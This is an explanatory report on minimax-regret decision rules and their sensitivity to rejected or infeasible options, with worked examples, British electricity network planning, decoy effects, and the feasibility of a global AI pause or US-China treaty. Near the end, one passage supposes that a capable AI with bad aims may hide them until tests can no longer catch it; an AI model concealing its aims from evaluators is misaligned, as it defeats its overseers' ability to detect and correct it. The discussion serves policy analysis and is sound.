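|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| X | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 2 | **2** | 0 | 2 |
| X and Y | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | **1** |

When Z isn't on the list, the planner picks X and Y. Adding Z makes the planner drop X and pick Y alone, even though the planner never carries out Z and Z has no effect on what X achieves. (The four selections that include Z have largest regrets between 3 and 6, so the planner picks none of them.)

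Y with Z changes the result because it gains 4 in scenario C. It cannot win, because it loses 1 in scenario B, where X and Y together gain 3. But it adds 2 to every other selection's regret in scenario C. This raises the maximum regret of X and Y together, which do worst in that scenario, but not that of Y alone, which already has a regret of 2 in scenario A.

Anderson and Zachary use the example to show that minimax regret fails even a weaker, project-based form of IIA, which requires only that removing an unchosen project not change which other projects are chosen. Maximin satisfies this requirement. They warn that firms could exploit the failure when the projects come from different firms. A competitor of the firm behind X could get X rejected by submitting Z, even if Z weren't good enough to be chosen.

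### Pairwise choices that run in a circle

The benchmark also moves when a planner compares options two at a time, because each pair is a menu of its own. Anderson and Zachary show that these pairwise choices can form a circle, with *y* preferred to *x*, *z* to *y* and *x* to *z*. The following payoffs, again made up, produce one:

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
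| *P* | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| *Q* | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| *R* | 0 | 20 | 10 |

When only two policies are available, the regret of one in a scenario is the amount by which the other beats it there, so minimax regret picks the policy with the largest lead in any single scenario. *P* beats *Q* by 10 in scenarios 1 and 2, but *Q* beats *P* by 20 in scenario 3, so minimax regret picks *Q*. It also picks *R* over *Q*, because *R* leads by 20 in scenario 2, and *P* over *R*, because *P* leads by 20 in scenario 1.

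If a committee compared two of these policies and then compared the winner with the third, it would always choose the third, so whoever set the order of the comparisons would control the outcome.

A circle needs at least three scenarios. With only two, choosing between a pair of policies means comparing their average payoffs, as the test for any two policies showed, and a ranking by averages can't be circular. A single menu can't produce a circle either, because each policy then has only one score. When all three policies are on the menu, they tie, each with a largest regret of 20.

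A circle also guarantees that the choice version of IIA fails. Whichever one of the three policies a planner picks, one of the others beats it in a pairwise comparison, so removing the third policy changes the choice.

### Could another way of combining regrets avoid this?

Anderson and Zachary's Lemma 2 implies that if a planner added up the squares of the regrets instead of looking only at the largest, changing the costs of a third option could still reorder the other two. The lemma applies when there are at least three options and a rule turns each option's regrets into a single score, with lower scores better. The score must change continuously and never fall when a regret rises. Any such rule that satisfies their form of IIA, under which changing the costs of a third option never reorders the other two, amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities.

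The idea of the proof fits into four steps:

1. Improving the third option can raise a benchmark, which adds the same regret to the other two. IIA forbids this from changing their order. So when a rule compares two lists of regrets, adding the same amounts to both must leave the order as it was.
2. Now suppose the rule finds two lists equally good, say (15, 0) and (0, 15), where the first number is the regret in the hard scenario and the second the regret in the easy one. Halfway between them is (7.5, 7.5). If the move from (15, 0) to the halfway point were an improvement, the same move again, from the halfway point to (0, 15), would by step 1 also be an improvement. The two ends would then not be equally good. So the halfway point must be exactly as good as the ends, and the same argument works for any other fraction of the way.
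3. Equally good lists therefore lie on straight lines, or on flat surfaces when there are more scenarios, and step 1 makes these parallel. Only a weighted sum of the regrets has this pattern. The weights can't be negative, since a higher regret never improves the score. Scaled to add up to 1, they are probabilities.
4. As with the average regrets in the AI example, the benchmarks then drop out of the comparison, so the rule amounts to minimizing expected cost.

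Minimax regret fails at step 2. It ranks the regret pairs (15, 0) and (0, 15) equally, since the largest regret in each is 15, but it ranks their midpoint (7.5, 7.5) higher, since the largest regret there is 7.5. Summing squared regrets fails in the same way, because the total is 225 for each original pair and 112.5 for the midpoint.

Some of the probabilities may be zero, so a rule that uses only one scenario also satisfies the lemma. The lemma covers only rules based on regrets. Maximin, which uses payoffs directly, satisfies IIA without probabilities. Anyone who wants to judge policies by regret without using probabilities has to accept failures of IIA.

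*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* makes a similar trade. It requires full IIA only for options whose payoffs depend on the data alone. Together with the other axioms, this gives the decision maker a unique probability distribution over the data. For the unknown facts behind the data, where full IIA isn't required, the decision maker may consider a range of distributions and guard against the worst of them.

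Even for one fixed menu, there may be no probabilities that justify the minimax-regret choice. Anderson and Zachary show this with three options whose costs across three scenarios are (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0). The lowest cost in each scenario is 0, so the costs are also the regrets. Minimax regret picks the first option because its largest regret is 4, while the largest regret of each other option is 5. But averaging the other two options' costs in each scenario gives (2.5, 2.5, 1), which is lower than the first option's cost in every scenario. Therefore, whatever the probabilities, at least one of those two has a lower expected cost than the first. The example answers people who sometimes defend the rule by saying that it treats all scenarios equally and should therefore come close to expected cost with equal probabilities.

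### Fixing the benchmark menu

Another remedy is to keep the benchmarks fixed by using one menu to set them and another to choose from, as in the treaty example. Halpern and Leung write *C*<sub>*M*</sub>(*M*′) for the options in *M*′ with the smallest maximum regret when the benchmarks come from *M*.

They introduced the notation to explain procrastination. A student has an exam in two days, which may turn out easy or hard. The following payoffs are invented but satisfy the conditions that Halpern and Leung set:

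| Plan | Payoff if the exam is easy | Payoff if the exam is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 25 |
| Play, then study | 10 | 10 |
| Play both days | 20 | 5 |

On the first day the benchmarks are 20 and 25. The largest regrets are 20 for studying on both days, 15 for playing and then studying, and 20 for playing on both days, so the student plays and plans to study the next day. By the second day it is too late to study on both days. If the student drops studying on both days from the comparison, the benchmark for a hard exam falls from 25 to 10. The largest regret is then 10 for studying and 5 for playing, so the student plays again, despite having learned nothing new about the exam. If that option stays in *M*, the largest regrets are still 15 for studying and 20 for playing, and the student studies as intended.

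Halpern and Leung's guarantee that a favourite stays the favourite as other options drop out works in the same way. With *M* fixed, each option's score doesn't depend on what else is in *M*′. The guarantee no longer holds when new information arrives. Keeping the lost plans in *M* is then still necessary to rule out reversals, but not sufficient. A government that expects to learn more from test results about how controllable AI is can't count on the guarantee.

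In the AI example, using two menus prevents the reversal that occurred when the legislature ruled out licensing. If licensing leaves *M*′ but stays in *M*, the hard benchmark remains 30. The slowdown still has a lower maximum regret than voluntary standards (15 versus 20). The recommendation therefore stays the same, but only because licensing still sets a benchmark after the government can no longer adopt it.

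Stability also doesn't settle which unavailable options should count. If the analyst adds the perfect pause to *M* and keeps it there, licensing wins with a largest regret of 50, and it still wins if voluntary standards or the slowdown is removed from *M*′. Leaving the perfect pause out of *M* also gives a stable recommendation, but for the slowdown. Halpern and Leung's result covers only changes to *M*′, and adding an option to *M* can still reverse the order.

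The student has a good reason to keep the lost plan in *M*, since studying on both days was possible at the start. The same reason applies to licensing, which was possible before the legislature acted. It doesn't apply to a pause that every country was certain to obey, because nobody could ever have chosen one. Halpern and Leung also see reasons to leave out plans that the decision maker can't achieve. The ranking then doesn't depend on those plans, and the search is simpler when the menu is large, as it is in choosing a career.

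## Where has a rejected or unavailable option mattered in practice?

British electricity planners have used minimax regret, which they call least worst regret, to decide when to build power lines and how much generating capacity to buy. In February 2025, academic advisers gave as one reason to replace the rule that rejected options can influence its results. None of the documents discussed below reports an investment that changed because of an infeasible option, but some contain enough figures to work out how close a decision came to changing.

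### How least worst regret chose power lines

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which took over from National Grid's system operator, plans Britain's high-voltage network. When the lines out of a region are full, the operator pays some generators to produce less and others elsewhere to produce more. A new line reduces these payments, but opening it too early wastes money on financing.

In NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025), analysts find the set of projects and opening years with the lowest total cost for each energy scenario separately. Some projects should open as early as possible in one scenario but later, or never, in another. For these, analysts use least worst regret to decide whether to spend money in the coming year to keep the earliest opening date or let the date slip.

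NESO illustrates this with two projects and three scenarios. Costs are in millions of pounds, and the benchmark in each scenario is the lowest cost.

| Decision for the coming year | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the earliest date for project 1 only | 149 | 100 | 145 | 102 |
| Keep it for project 2 only | 98 | 65 | 140 | 51 |
| Keep it for both | 200 | 98 | 135 | 153 |
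| Let both slip | 47 | 68 | 150 | **15** |

The planner delays both projects. Two of the three benchmarks come from plans it rejected, but removing any one of those plans doesn't change the decision. The recommendation would change to keeping the early date for project 2 only if an added plan cost less than 99 in scenario C, where the best listed plan costs 135. (NESO's table gives one regret as 5 where the subtraction gives 10, but this doesn't affect the result.)

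The procedure excluded one kind of infeasible option by not letting any project open before its earliest possible date. But NESO ran the economic assessment first and rated deliverability separately, so a plan could in principle set a regret benchmark and then fail the deliverability assessment.

### The regulator's first complaint

In December 2015 Ofgem, the energy regulator, told National Grid that the Gone Green scenario looked increasingly over-optimistic and, combined with least worst regret, could lead to inefficient plans. In September 2016 it asked National Grid to review its method. Ofgem feared "false positives", meaning recommendations to build a line too early or to build one that would be underused.

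The operator defended the rule. Its reply, NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, concedes that the results depend on the balance between the scenarios with the least and the most need for new lines. But choosing by expected value, the main alternative, requires a weight for each scenario, and the operator argued that such weights are subjective and open to abuse. It kept least worst regret and added two safeguards. A committee, with Ofgem observers present, would examine recommendations that weren't clear-cut, and analysts would calculate how probable each scenario would have to be to justify an investment.

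In its method for 2021/22, the operator, NESO, permanently adopted "least worst weighted regret" after a trial. This approach multiplies the regrets in each scenario by a weight before finding the largest. Analysts varied the weights to help the committee discuss marginal projects. Weighting changes how much each scenario counts, but each scenario's benchmark still depends on which options are included.

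### A cheaper option that nobody chooses

In December 2016, a consultant showed at a conference in Cambridge that the choice made under the operator's rule could also depend on an option the rule rejected. *Methods for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kvekvetsia, 2016) compared three investments, D1, D2 and D3. D1 is cheap to build and expensive to run, D3 is the opposite, and D2 is in between. Demand may turn out to be 1, 4 or 6 units. Each investment's total cost is its building cost plus its running cost per unit times demand. The figures are illustrative.

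| Investment | Building cost | Running cost per unit | Total, demand 1 | Total, demand 4 | Total, demand 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 at first | 10 | 14 | 24 | 66 | 94 |
| D1 after a price cut | 10 | 11 | 21 | 54 | 76 |
| D2 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 36 | 44 |
| D3 | 30 | 1 | 31 | 34 | 36 |

Kvekvetsia then applied two rules, least worst regret and lowest expected cost, with probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 per cent for the three levels of demand.

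| Investment | Largest regret, D1 at 14 | Largest regret, D1 at 11 | Expected cost, D1 at 14 | Expected cost, D1 at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 58 | 40 | 64.6 | 52.9 |
| D2 | 8 | **8** | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| D3 | **7** | 10 | **33.9** | **33.9** |

The price cut on D1 changes the least-worst-regret choice from D3 to D2, even though D1 still comes last under both rules. When demand is 1, the lowest available cost falls from 24 to 21, which adds 3 to the regrets of D2 and D3. This raises D3's largest regret from 7 to 10, but D2's largest regret occurs when demand is 6 and stays at 8. The lowest-expected-cost choice remains D3.

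A small cut in the running cost is enough to make D2 win. D2 and D3 tie at a running cost of 13, and D2 wins just below that. Nothing in the example makes D1 impossible, but the calculation would be the same if a manufacturer had promised the lower running cost and no real plant could achieve it.

Kvekvetsia's slides also include figures from a real decision, National Grid's choice of 53.8 gigawatts of generating capacity for the winter of 2017/18. The figures come from a simplified table, which leaves out the scenarios that didn't affect the final choice.

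| Scenario | 51 GW | 52.8 GW | 53.8 GW | 55.6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm weather | 2,558 | 2,598 | 2,640 | 2,725 |
| Base case | 2,734 | 2,651 | 2,664 | 2,730 |
| Cold weather | 2,950 | 2,727 | 2,705 | 2,739 |
| 2.8 GW fails to appear | 3,863 | 3,050 | 2,871 | 2,788 |
| **Largest regret** | 1,075 | 262 | **83** | 167 |

On these figures, the rejected capacities made no difference, because 53.8 GW still has the smallest maximum regret when any one or two of them are removed. In the closest case, 55.6 GW has a maximum regret of 85, compared with 83 for 53.8 GW.

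An imaginary option could have changed the result more easily. Suppose an analyst had added a contract for perfectly reliable emergency power that was very expensive in warm weather but cost less than 2,704 if the 2.8 GW failed to appear. That threshold is only 3 per cent below the cost of the cheapest listed option in that scenario. The regret from choosing 53.8 GW in that scenario would have risen above 167, and the recommendation would have moved to 55.6 GW. There is no sign that anyone proposed such a contract.

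The same figures illustrate the more familiar complaint that minimax regret ignores probabilities. Assuming the other three scenarios are equally likely, 53.8 GW also has the lowest expected cost if the probability of the missing 2.8 GW is between about 6 and 42 per cent. Below that range 52.8 GW is cheaper on average, and above it 55.6 GW is.

### From a complaint about scenarios to one about options

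In 2020, the academics Dent, French and Zachary advised Ofgem on planning for net-zero carbon emissions. In *Decision making for future energy systems*, they were "very uncomfortable" with the common view that least worst regret is objective. They argued that a few extreme scenarios usually decide the result, and that the analysts who pick those scenarios may be remote from the people who make the decision. The rule also ignores how likely the scenarios are, and it assumes that gains and losses are comparable across scenarios, which may not hold if society changes greatly.

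None of these objections concerns a rejected option. The closest discussion is in an endnote, where Dent and colleagues point out that the best available decision may be good in most scenarios but best in none. They therefore call it a mistake to assume, as some analysts do, that the menu should contain only decisions that are best in some scenario. The conditional slowdown is such a decision, good in most scenarios but best in none, so this assumption would have excluded it from the AI example. Dent and colleagues add that the assumption can lead planners to invent scenarios just to get more decisions onto the menu.

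They suggest using the formal analysis to produce several good options and then checking whether each is manageable, for instance whether it requires too many changes at once. This raises a further difficulty for anyone who keeps using the rule, because an option that fails the check may already have set a benchmark, and the planner would then have to recalculate the other options' regrets.

Five years later, three Edinburgh academics, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), raised the objection to rejected options in *CSNP*, a note for NESO. They pointed out that least worst regret fails the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because which of two decisions it ranks higher can depend on data about a third, "even though the latter is not itself sensible". They also warned that interested parties could game the rule by adding a decision with carefully chosen costs, citing the theorem behind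 the recipe for making a chosen policy win.

"Not sensible" is broader than "impossible". It covers a power line that could be built but would be a bad buy, as well as one that nobody could build. Dent and colleagues give no example of a firm gaming the rule or of a decision that changed. They treat the failure of IIA as evidence of a deeper problem, that the rule has no basis in probability. They say weighted regret has the same problem, because no theory of probability leads to multiplying regrets by weights and then keeping only the largest.

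### The recommendation to replace the rule

The note was part of a project to find an economic decision tool for the Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP), a new long-term plan for Britain's energy networks. According to NESO's *CSNP Decision Making Tool*, the project ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and cost £90,000. NESO was about to plan the nearer term around one energy pathway instead of several scenarios, and it wanted to build some lines ahead of need. It started the project because it suspected that a cautious rule designed for several scenarios would no longer fit, not because of concerns about IIA.

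*CSNP*, the project's main report (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), starts with 51 requirements from NESO staff. It narrows a long list of methods to four and scores those against weighted criteria. Ease of explanation has the largest weight, at 19 per cent. Least worst regret came second to robust Bayesian analysis, which looks for an option whose expected cost stays lowest, or nearly lowest, under many different sets of probabilities. The Edinburgh academics reviewed the choice separately and made the same recommendation.

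In the main report, Palmer and colleagues object to least worst regret mainly because it depends on the choice of scenarios, is cautious and doesn't account for likelihoods. They also misdescribe regret in words, as an option's cost in one scenario minus *that same option's* lowest cost across all scenarios. Their formula correctly subtracts the lowest cost of *any* option in the scenario. Under the verbal definition, other options could never affect an option's score, so a reader who relied on it wouldn't see how the problem in the Edinburgh note could arise.

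Palmer and colleagues then compared the two methods on data from an earlier network assessment that NESO had anonymised. The data covered four scenarios and five possible projects, A to E, which gave 32 combinations, including building nothing. Building all five ranked best under least worst regret, with a maximum regret of £1.5 million. It also ranked best under robust Bayesian analysis, with the lowest expected cost in 99.4 per cent of the sets of probabilities tried. Building only A, B and C had the lowest expected cost in nearly all the rest.

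Because the methods agreed, Palmer and colleagues tried a second version, in which building all five projects cost £10 million (0.04 per cent) more in one scenario. Least worst regret switched to building four projects and leaving out D. Robust Bayesian analysis also ranked those four first, but in only 57 per cent of the sets of probabilities, and it ranked all five first in almost all the others. The methods therefore agreed again, but robust Bayesian analysis also showed how close the decision was.

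The second version didn't test the flaw that the Edinburgh academics described, because it changed the cost of the leading option itself, and any sensible rule may respond to that. A test of IIA would remove a combination that neither method chose, or change its cost, and then check whether the two leading combinations switched order. Kvekvetsia's example does this with invented figures.

The recommendation did not bind NESO. In March 2025, a month after the advisers reported, NESO issued the procedure described above, which still used least worst regret for a transitional plan. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) proposed only to explore robust Bayesian analysis while the methodology for the new plan was being developed.

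### What the 2026 methodology adopted

In its *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (April 2026), NESO ultimately chose to assess electricity network designs against a single energy pathway instead of using either method. It compares shortlisted designs by net present value (benefits minus costs, with future amounts discounted), together with evidence that analysts can't express in money. Ofgem's *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology* accepted the methodology on two conditions, both requiring more detail on limited areas.

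Comparing designs in a single scenario avoids the flaw, but only by leaving the main uncertainty out of the central comparison. Analysts reintroduce some of that uncertainty in later tests, where they may vary building costs, delivery dates and the weather, or try the chosen design against other energy pathways.

The new method also considers feasibility earlier. NESO discards any project that is infeasible or offers less benefit than a comparable one before combining projects into network designs. It first compares designs using each project's most likely delivery date, whereas the older method started from the earliest possible date. An unrealistically fast project is therefore less likely to inflate the regret calculated for the alternatives.

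NESO's new method drops least worst regret, but one of its steps can still let a rejected design affect whether others are shortlisted. NESO ranks designs separately on environment, community, deliverability and operability, and its illustration shortlists those in the top five on all four. Suppose a design just qualifies, ranking fifth on community and higher on everything else. Then a new design is added that is excellent for communities but ranks last on operability. The new design misses the shortlist, but it pushes the older one down to sixth on community and so off the shortlist too. NESO can limit this effect by widening the cut-off when designs perform unevenly, and its earlier filter should remove impossible projects.

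### Decoys and phantom options

Options that people don't choose influence their decisions even when they aren't using a formula. Researchers call one form of this the decoy effect. A decoy is worse in every respect than one of the other options, but not than all of them. Few people choose the decoy, but including it leads more people to choose the option that beats it in every respect.

*Maximin Safety* recounts an experiment in which researchers offered 106 people a choice between $6 in cash and a good pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. They offered 115 other people the same choice plus a second, unattractive pen. Only 2 per cent took the unattractive pen, but the share choosing the good one rose to 46 per cent. With groups of this size, a rise of ten points is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could account for it. Better evidence comes from the range of other studies the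 paper lists, which cover choices of cameras, restaurants, health plans and political candidates, among others. Experimenters have also found the effect in honeybees and grey jays.

Minimax regret can't produce this effect, because regret is never measured against a decoy. The paper illustrates the difference with a camera buyer who doesn't know whether she will go on safari or to the World Cup.

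| Camera | Payoff on safari | Payoff at the World Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Travel camera | 4 | 4 |
| Sports camera | 2 | 6 |
| Obsolete travel camera (decoy) | 3 | 3 |

Without the decoy, the travel and sports cameras tie, each with a largest regret of 2. Adding the decoy changes neither figure. *Maximin Safety* proposes a rule that does take the decoy into account. It measures how far each option is above the worst option in each scenario and picks the one whose smallest margin is largest. With the decoy present, the rule picks the travel camera, which is at least 1 above the worst camera in both scenarios, while the sports camera is the worst on safari.

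Researchers call decoys that aren't available *phantom decoys*. *Maximin Safety* notes that even the recent memory of an option can be enough to produce a decoy effect. An infeasible ideal AI policy is a phantom decoy. Unlike an ordinary decoy, a phantom may be good enough to set a benchmark for measuring regret, and it can then change the minimax-regret choice.

Suppose the shop also displays a sold-out travel camera worth 5 in both scenarios, an invented figure. The benchmark on safari rises from 4 to 5. The sports camera's largest regret rises to 3 while the travel camera's stays at 2, so a buyer who minimizes maximum regret now takes the ordinary travel camera. If the sold-out model were instead a better sports camera, worth 3 on safari and 7 at the World Cup, she would take the ordinary sports camera. Each sold-out model shifts the choice toward the available camera it improves on. With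 two scenarios, this holds whenever the unavailable option is better than one of the two available options in both scenarios and better than the other in only one. The perfect pause similarly helped licensing against voluntary standards by raising the benchmark in the scenario where licensing was already ahead.

A shift like this in an experiment wouldn't show that people were minimizing regret. In the pen experiment, the buyers could see what they were getting. If they also knew how much they would value each item, there was only one scenario, and minimizing maximum regret would mean taking the item they valued most, regardless of the other options. An explanation based on regret would have to assume that they were unsure how much they would like the pen, and even then the unattractive pen shouldn't have affected their choices.

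Adding a terrible option can change the ranking under the safety rule, which explains the decoy effect, just as adding an ideal option can change the ranking under minimax regret. In the AI example, the safety rule first picks the conditional slowdown, which is at least 12 above the worst policy in both scenarios. Licensing and voluntary standards are each the worst policy in one scenario, so their smallest margin is zero. Adding a disastrous policy worth 5 if AI is hard to control and 0 if it is easy raises the smallest margins to 25 for licensing, 17 for the slowdown and 5 for voluntary standards, so the safety rule now picks licensing. The disastrous policy doesn't affect minimax regret, which still recommends the slowdown.

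## How far are a perfect global pause and a flawless treaty from what can be done?

The perfect global pause and the flawless treaty are hypothetical, but each resembles a detailed proposal. The closest to the pause is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It calls on governments to stop all progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

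The nearest thing to the flawless treaty is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China jointly supervise and slow AI research, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 and the world gets most of the benefits along the way. The project calls this Plan A and recommends it, but doesn't predict that it will happen.

Either plan would perform as well as the ideals only if every relevant state joined, inspectors detected violations, enforcement was prompt, new algorithms didn't undo the limits, the arrangement lasted, and it ended at the right time. Even if each of these six conditions is likely, it can be unlikely that all of them hold. For example, if each had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 26 per cent.

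### What the two plans would allow

Scher and colleagues would limit AI by limiting computation. Their coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and would approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low enough to rule out repeating the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but people could still use existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

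Plan A allows far more AI development. The two countries raise a cap on AI capabilities together, stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human experts, and use those systems to work on controlling more capable ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, openly states its central premise that the American government makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would and cheat when it benefits them.

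### Would every relevant state join?

A country that stops alone gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow the United States and China, with access to AI infrastructure as a reward and sanctions as a threat.

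The best precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Most people count the treaty as a success because there might have been many more nuclear states without it. A halt to superintelligence would have to meet a stricter standard because, by Scher and colleagues' own account, a single breakout anywhere would be comparable in danger to a large nuclear war.

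AI would in one respect be easier to control by treaty than uranium, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries' signatures would therefore be helpful but not strictly necessary. China may also have a selfish reason to sign, since it is behind in AI and an enforced tie would improve its position. So a treaty that covers nearly all the relevant hardware is conceivable. But the perfect pause assumes that every country takes part, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never achieved.

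### Would inspectors notice a violation?

Inspectors would have to find the chips and then check what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues propose finding them by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, measurements of power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to find because auditors can follow them from the factory.

Checking how the chips are used is harder. The basic task is to distinguish training (creating or improving a model) from inference (running a finished one). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the available methods into those built into the chip, those outside it and those that rely on people. A chip could issue a tamper-proof certificate of the work it has done. Inspectors could tap the network that links the chips, measure electricity use, or repeat a sample of the declared work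 to see whether the results match. Employees could report what the instruments miss. Combining these methods means that a cheat must defeat all of them.

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet in a form that two hostile governments would trust. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continued physical access to the chips at first, because remote methods are at an early stage and an owner could refuse to update a chip's software. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* includes kits that would restrict existing data centres to inference in its list of things still to build. Money is a smaller obstacle. Citing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add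 between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

The known gap is the hardware that inspectors never find. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share. For every million H100s in the world, 1.5 per cent is 15,000. Gathered in one place and running at half their rated speed, 15,000 chips would pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in under two days, but a run a thousand times larger would take them more than four years. How much the gap matters therefore depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows.

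The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. It also thinks a programme running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. But that second conclusion applies to Plan A, under which the open projects keep advancing. Under a complete halt, a covert programme would eventually overtake them if it kept going. The AI Futures Project acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert programmes, and its members disagreed about them while writing the scenario.

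### Would enforcement be prompt?

Someone has to decide whether an odd instrument reading is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. Under the draft agreement, states start with a dispute process, then turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and may use other means to disrupt the work if those fail. Sanctions usually take months or years to have an effect. They also work best against weak countries, while the two countries with the most hardware lead the coalition.

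Scher and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off. If governments dismantled the existing chips and factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would leave plenty of time to respond. The draft keeps the chips so that people can continue using today's AI, which leaves less time to respond. A government might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the agreement to race against it, a choice that no one faces in a perfect pause.

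### Can limits on chips survive better algorithms?

Limits on hardware work only while dangerous systems need a lot of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP now would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. The run would then need no permission, and the 16 chips that anyone may own could finish it in about two weeks, again assuming they run at half speed. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about two years' worth of progress.

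The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which may be few enough for governments to monitor. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers among them and allow only listed methods in monitored training runs. But ideas are harder to track than chips, which have serial numbers and need power, and a new approach that needed few chips would escape most of the agreement's controls.

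Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress, but it calls for companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices. In the discussion after its release, one critic argued that researchers would probably find, and share, an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Kokotajlo's side replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant warned that if inspectors from both governments learned of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other knowing. Neither plan gets the full benefit of both openness, which helps catch cheats, and secrecy, which helps contain ideas.

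### Would it last, and end at the right time?

Arms control agreements have a mixed record. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until the last of them broke down over the war in Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An AI agreement that needs to last a decade is within the range of what governments have sustained. One that needs to last five decades would have to match the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 despite North Korea's withdrawal.

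A pause that collapses could also leave the world worse off than before. Kokotajlo notes that computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so a race that resumed later might start with ten or a hundred times as much and go faster. His remedy is to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal fails. No one knows whether a government would go through with that in the middle of a crisis with its chief rival.

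The ideal pause ends when researchers know how to control what they build, which assumes they can tell when they have reached that point. As evidence, Scher and colleagues suggest a field with a years-long record of solving such problems and an established consensus that its methods work. Kokotajlo explains why even this might mislead. A capable system with bad aims may understand its position and hide those aims until it no longer needs to, so tests can't reveal some of the worst failures. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if Plan A goes ahead, whereas the ideal treaty would avoid nearly all the dangers.

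Waiting too long is also risky. Astral Codex Ten lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that advanced AI might help reduce, and argues that further delay eventually adds more risk than it removes. The author guesses that this point is decades away. The point is much nearer if AI turns out to be easy to control, but both governments would still have to be convinced of that before they lifted the limits.

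### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Support for slowing down had become respectable by the end of 2026. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that his company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. He also called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. On the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that progress past each capability threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical*. They wanted shared standards so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind, effectively admitting that voluntary restraint is fragile. A six-week delay is also far shorter than the decade in Plan A, and Anthropic can call it off.

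Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements, ban superintelligence permanently and expose executives to decades in prison. Congress hasn't passed it, and according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, he plans to revive it in January. An American law would bind American companies, so on Scher and colleagues' estimate it would gain about six months unless China followed. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about the United States acting first. He now favours regulating at home and then inviting China to match it, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow as well.

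In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Before the channel can work, an expert explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each country must require its own companies to report incidents, and the two must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

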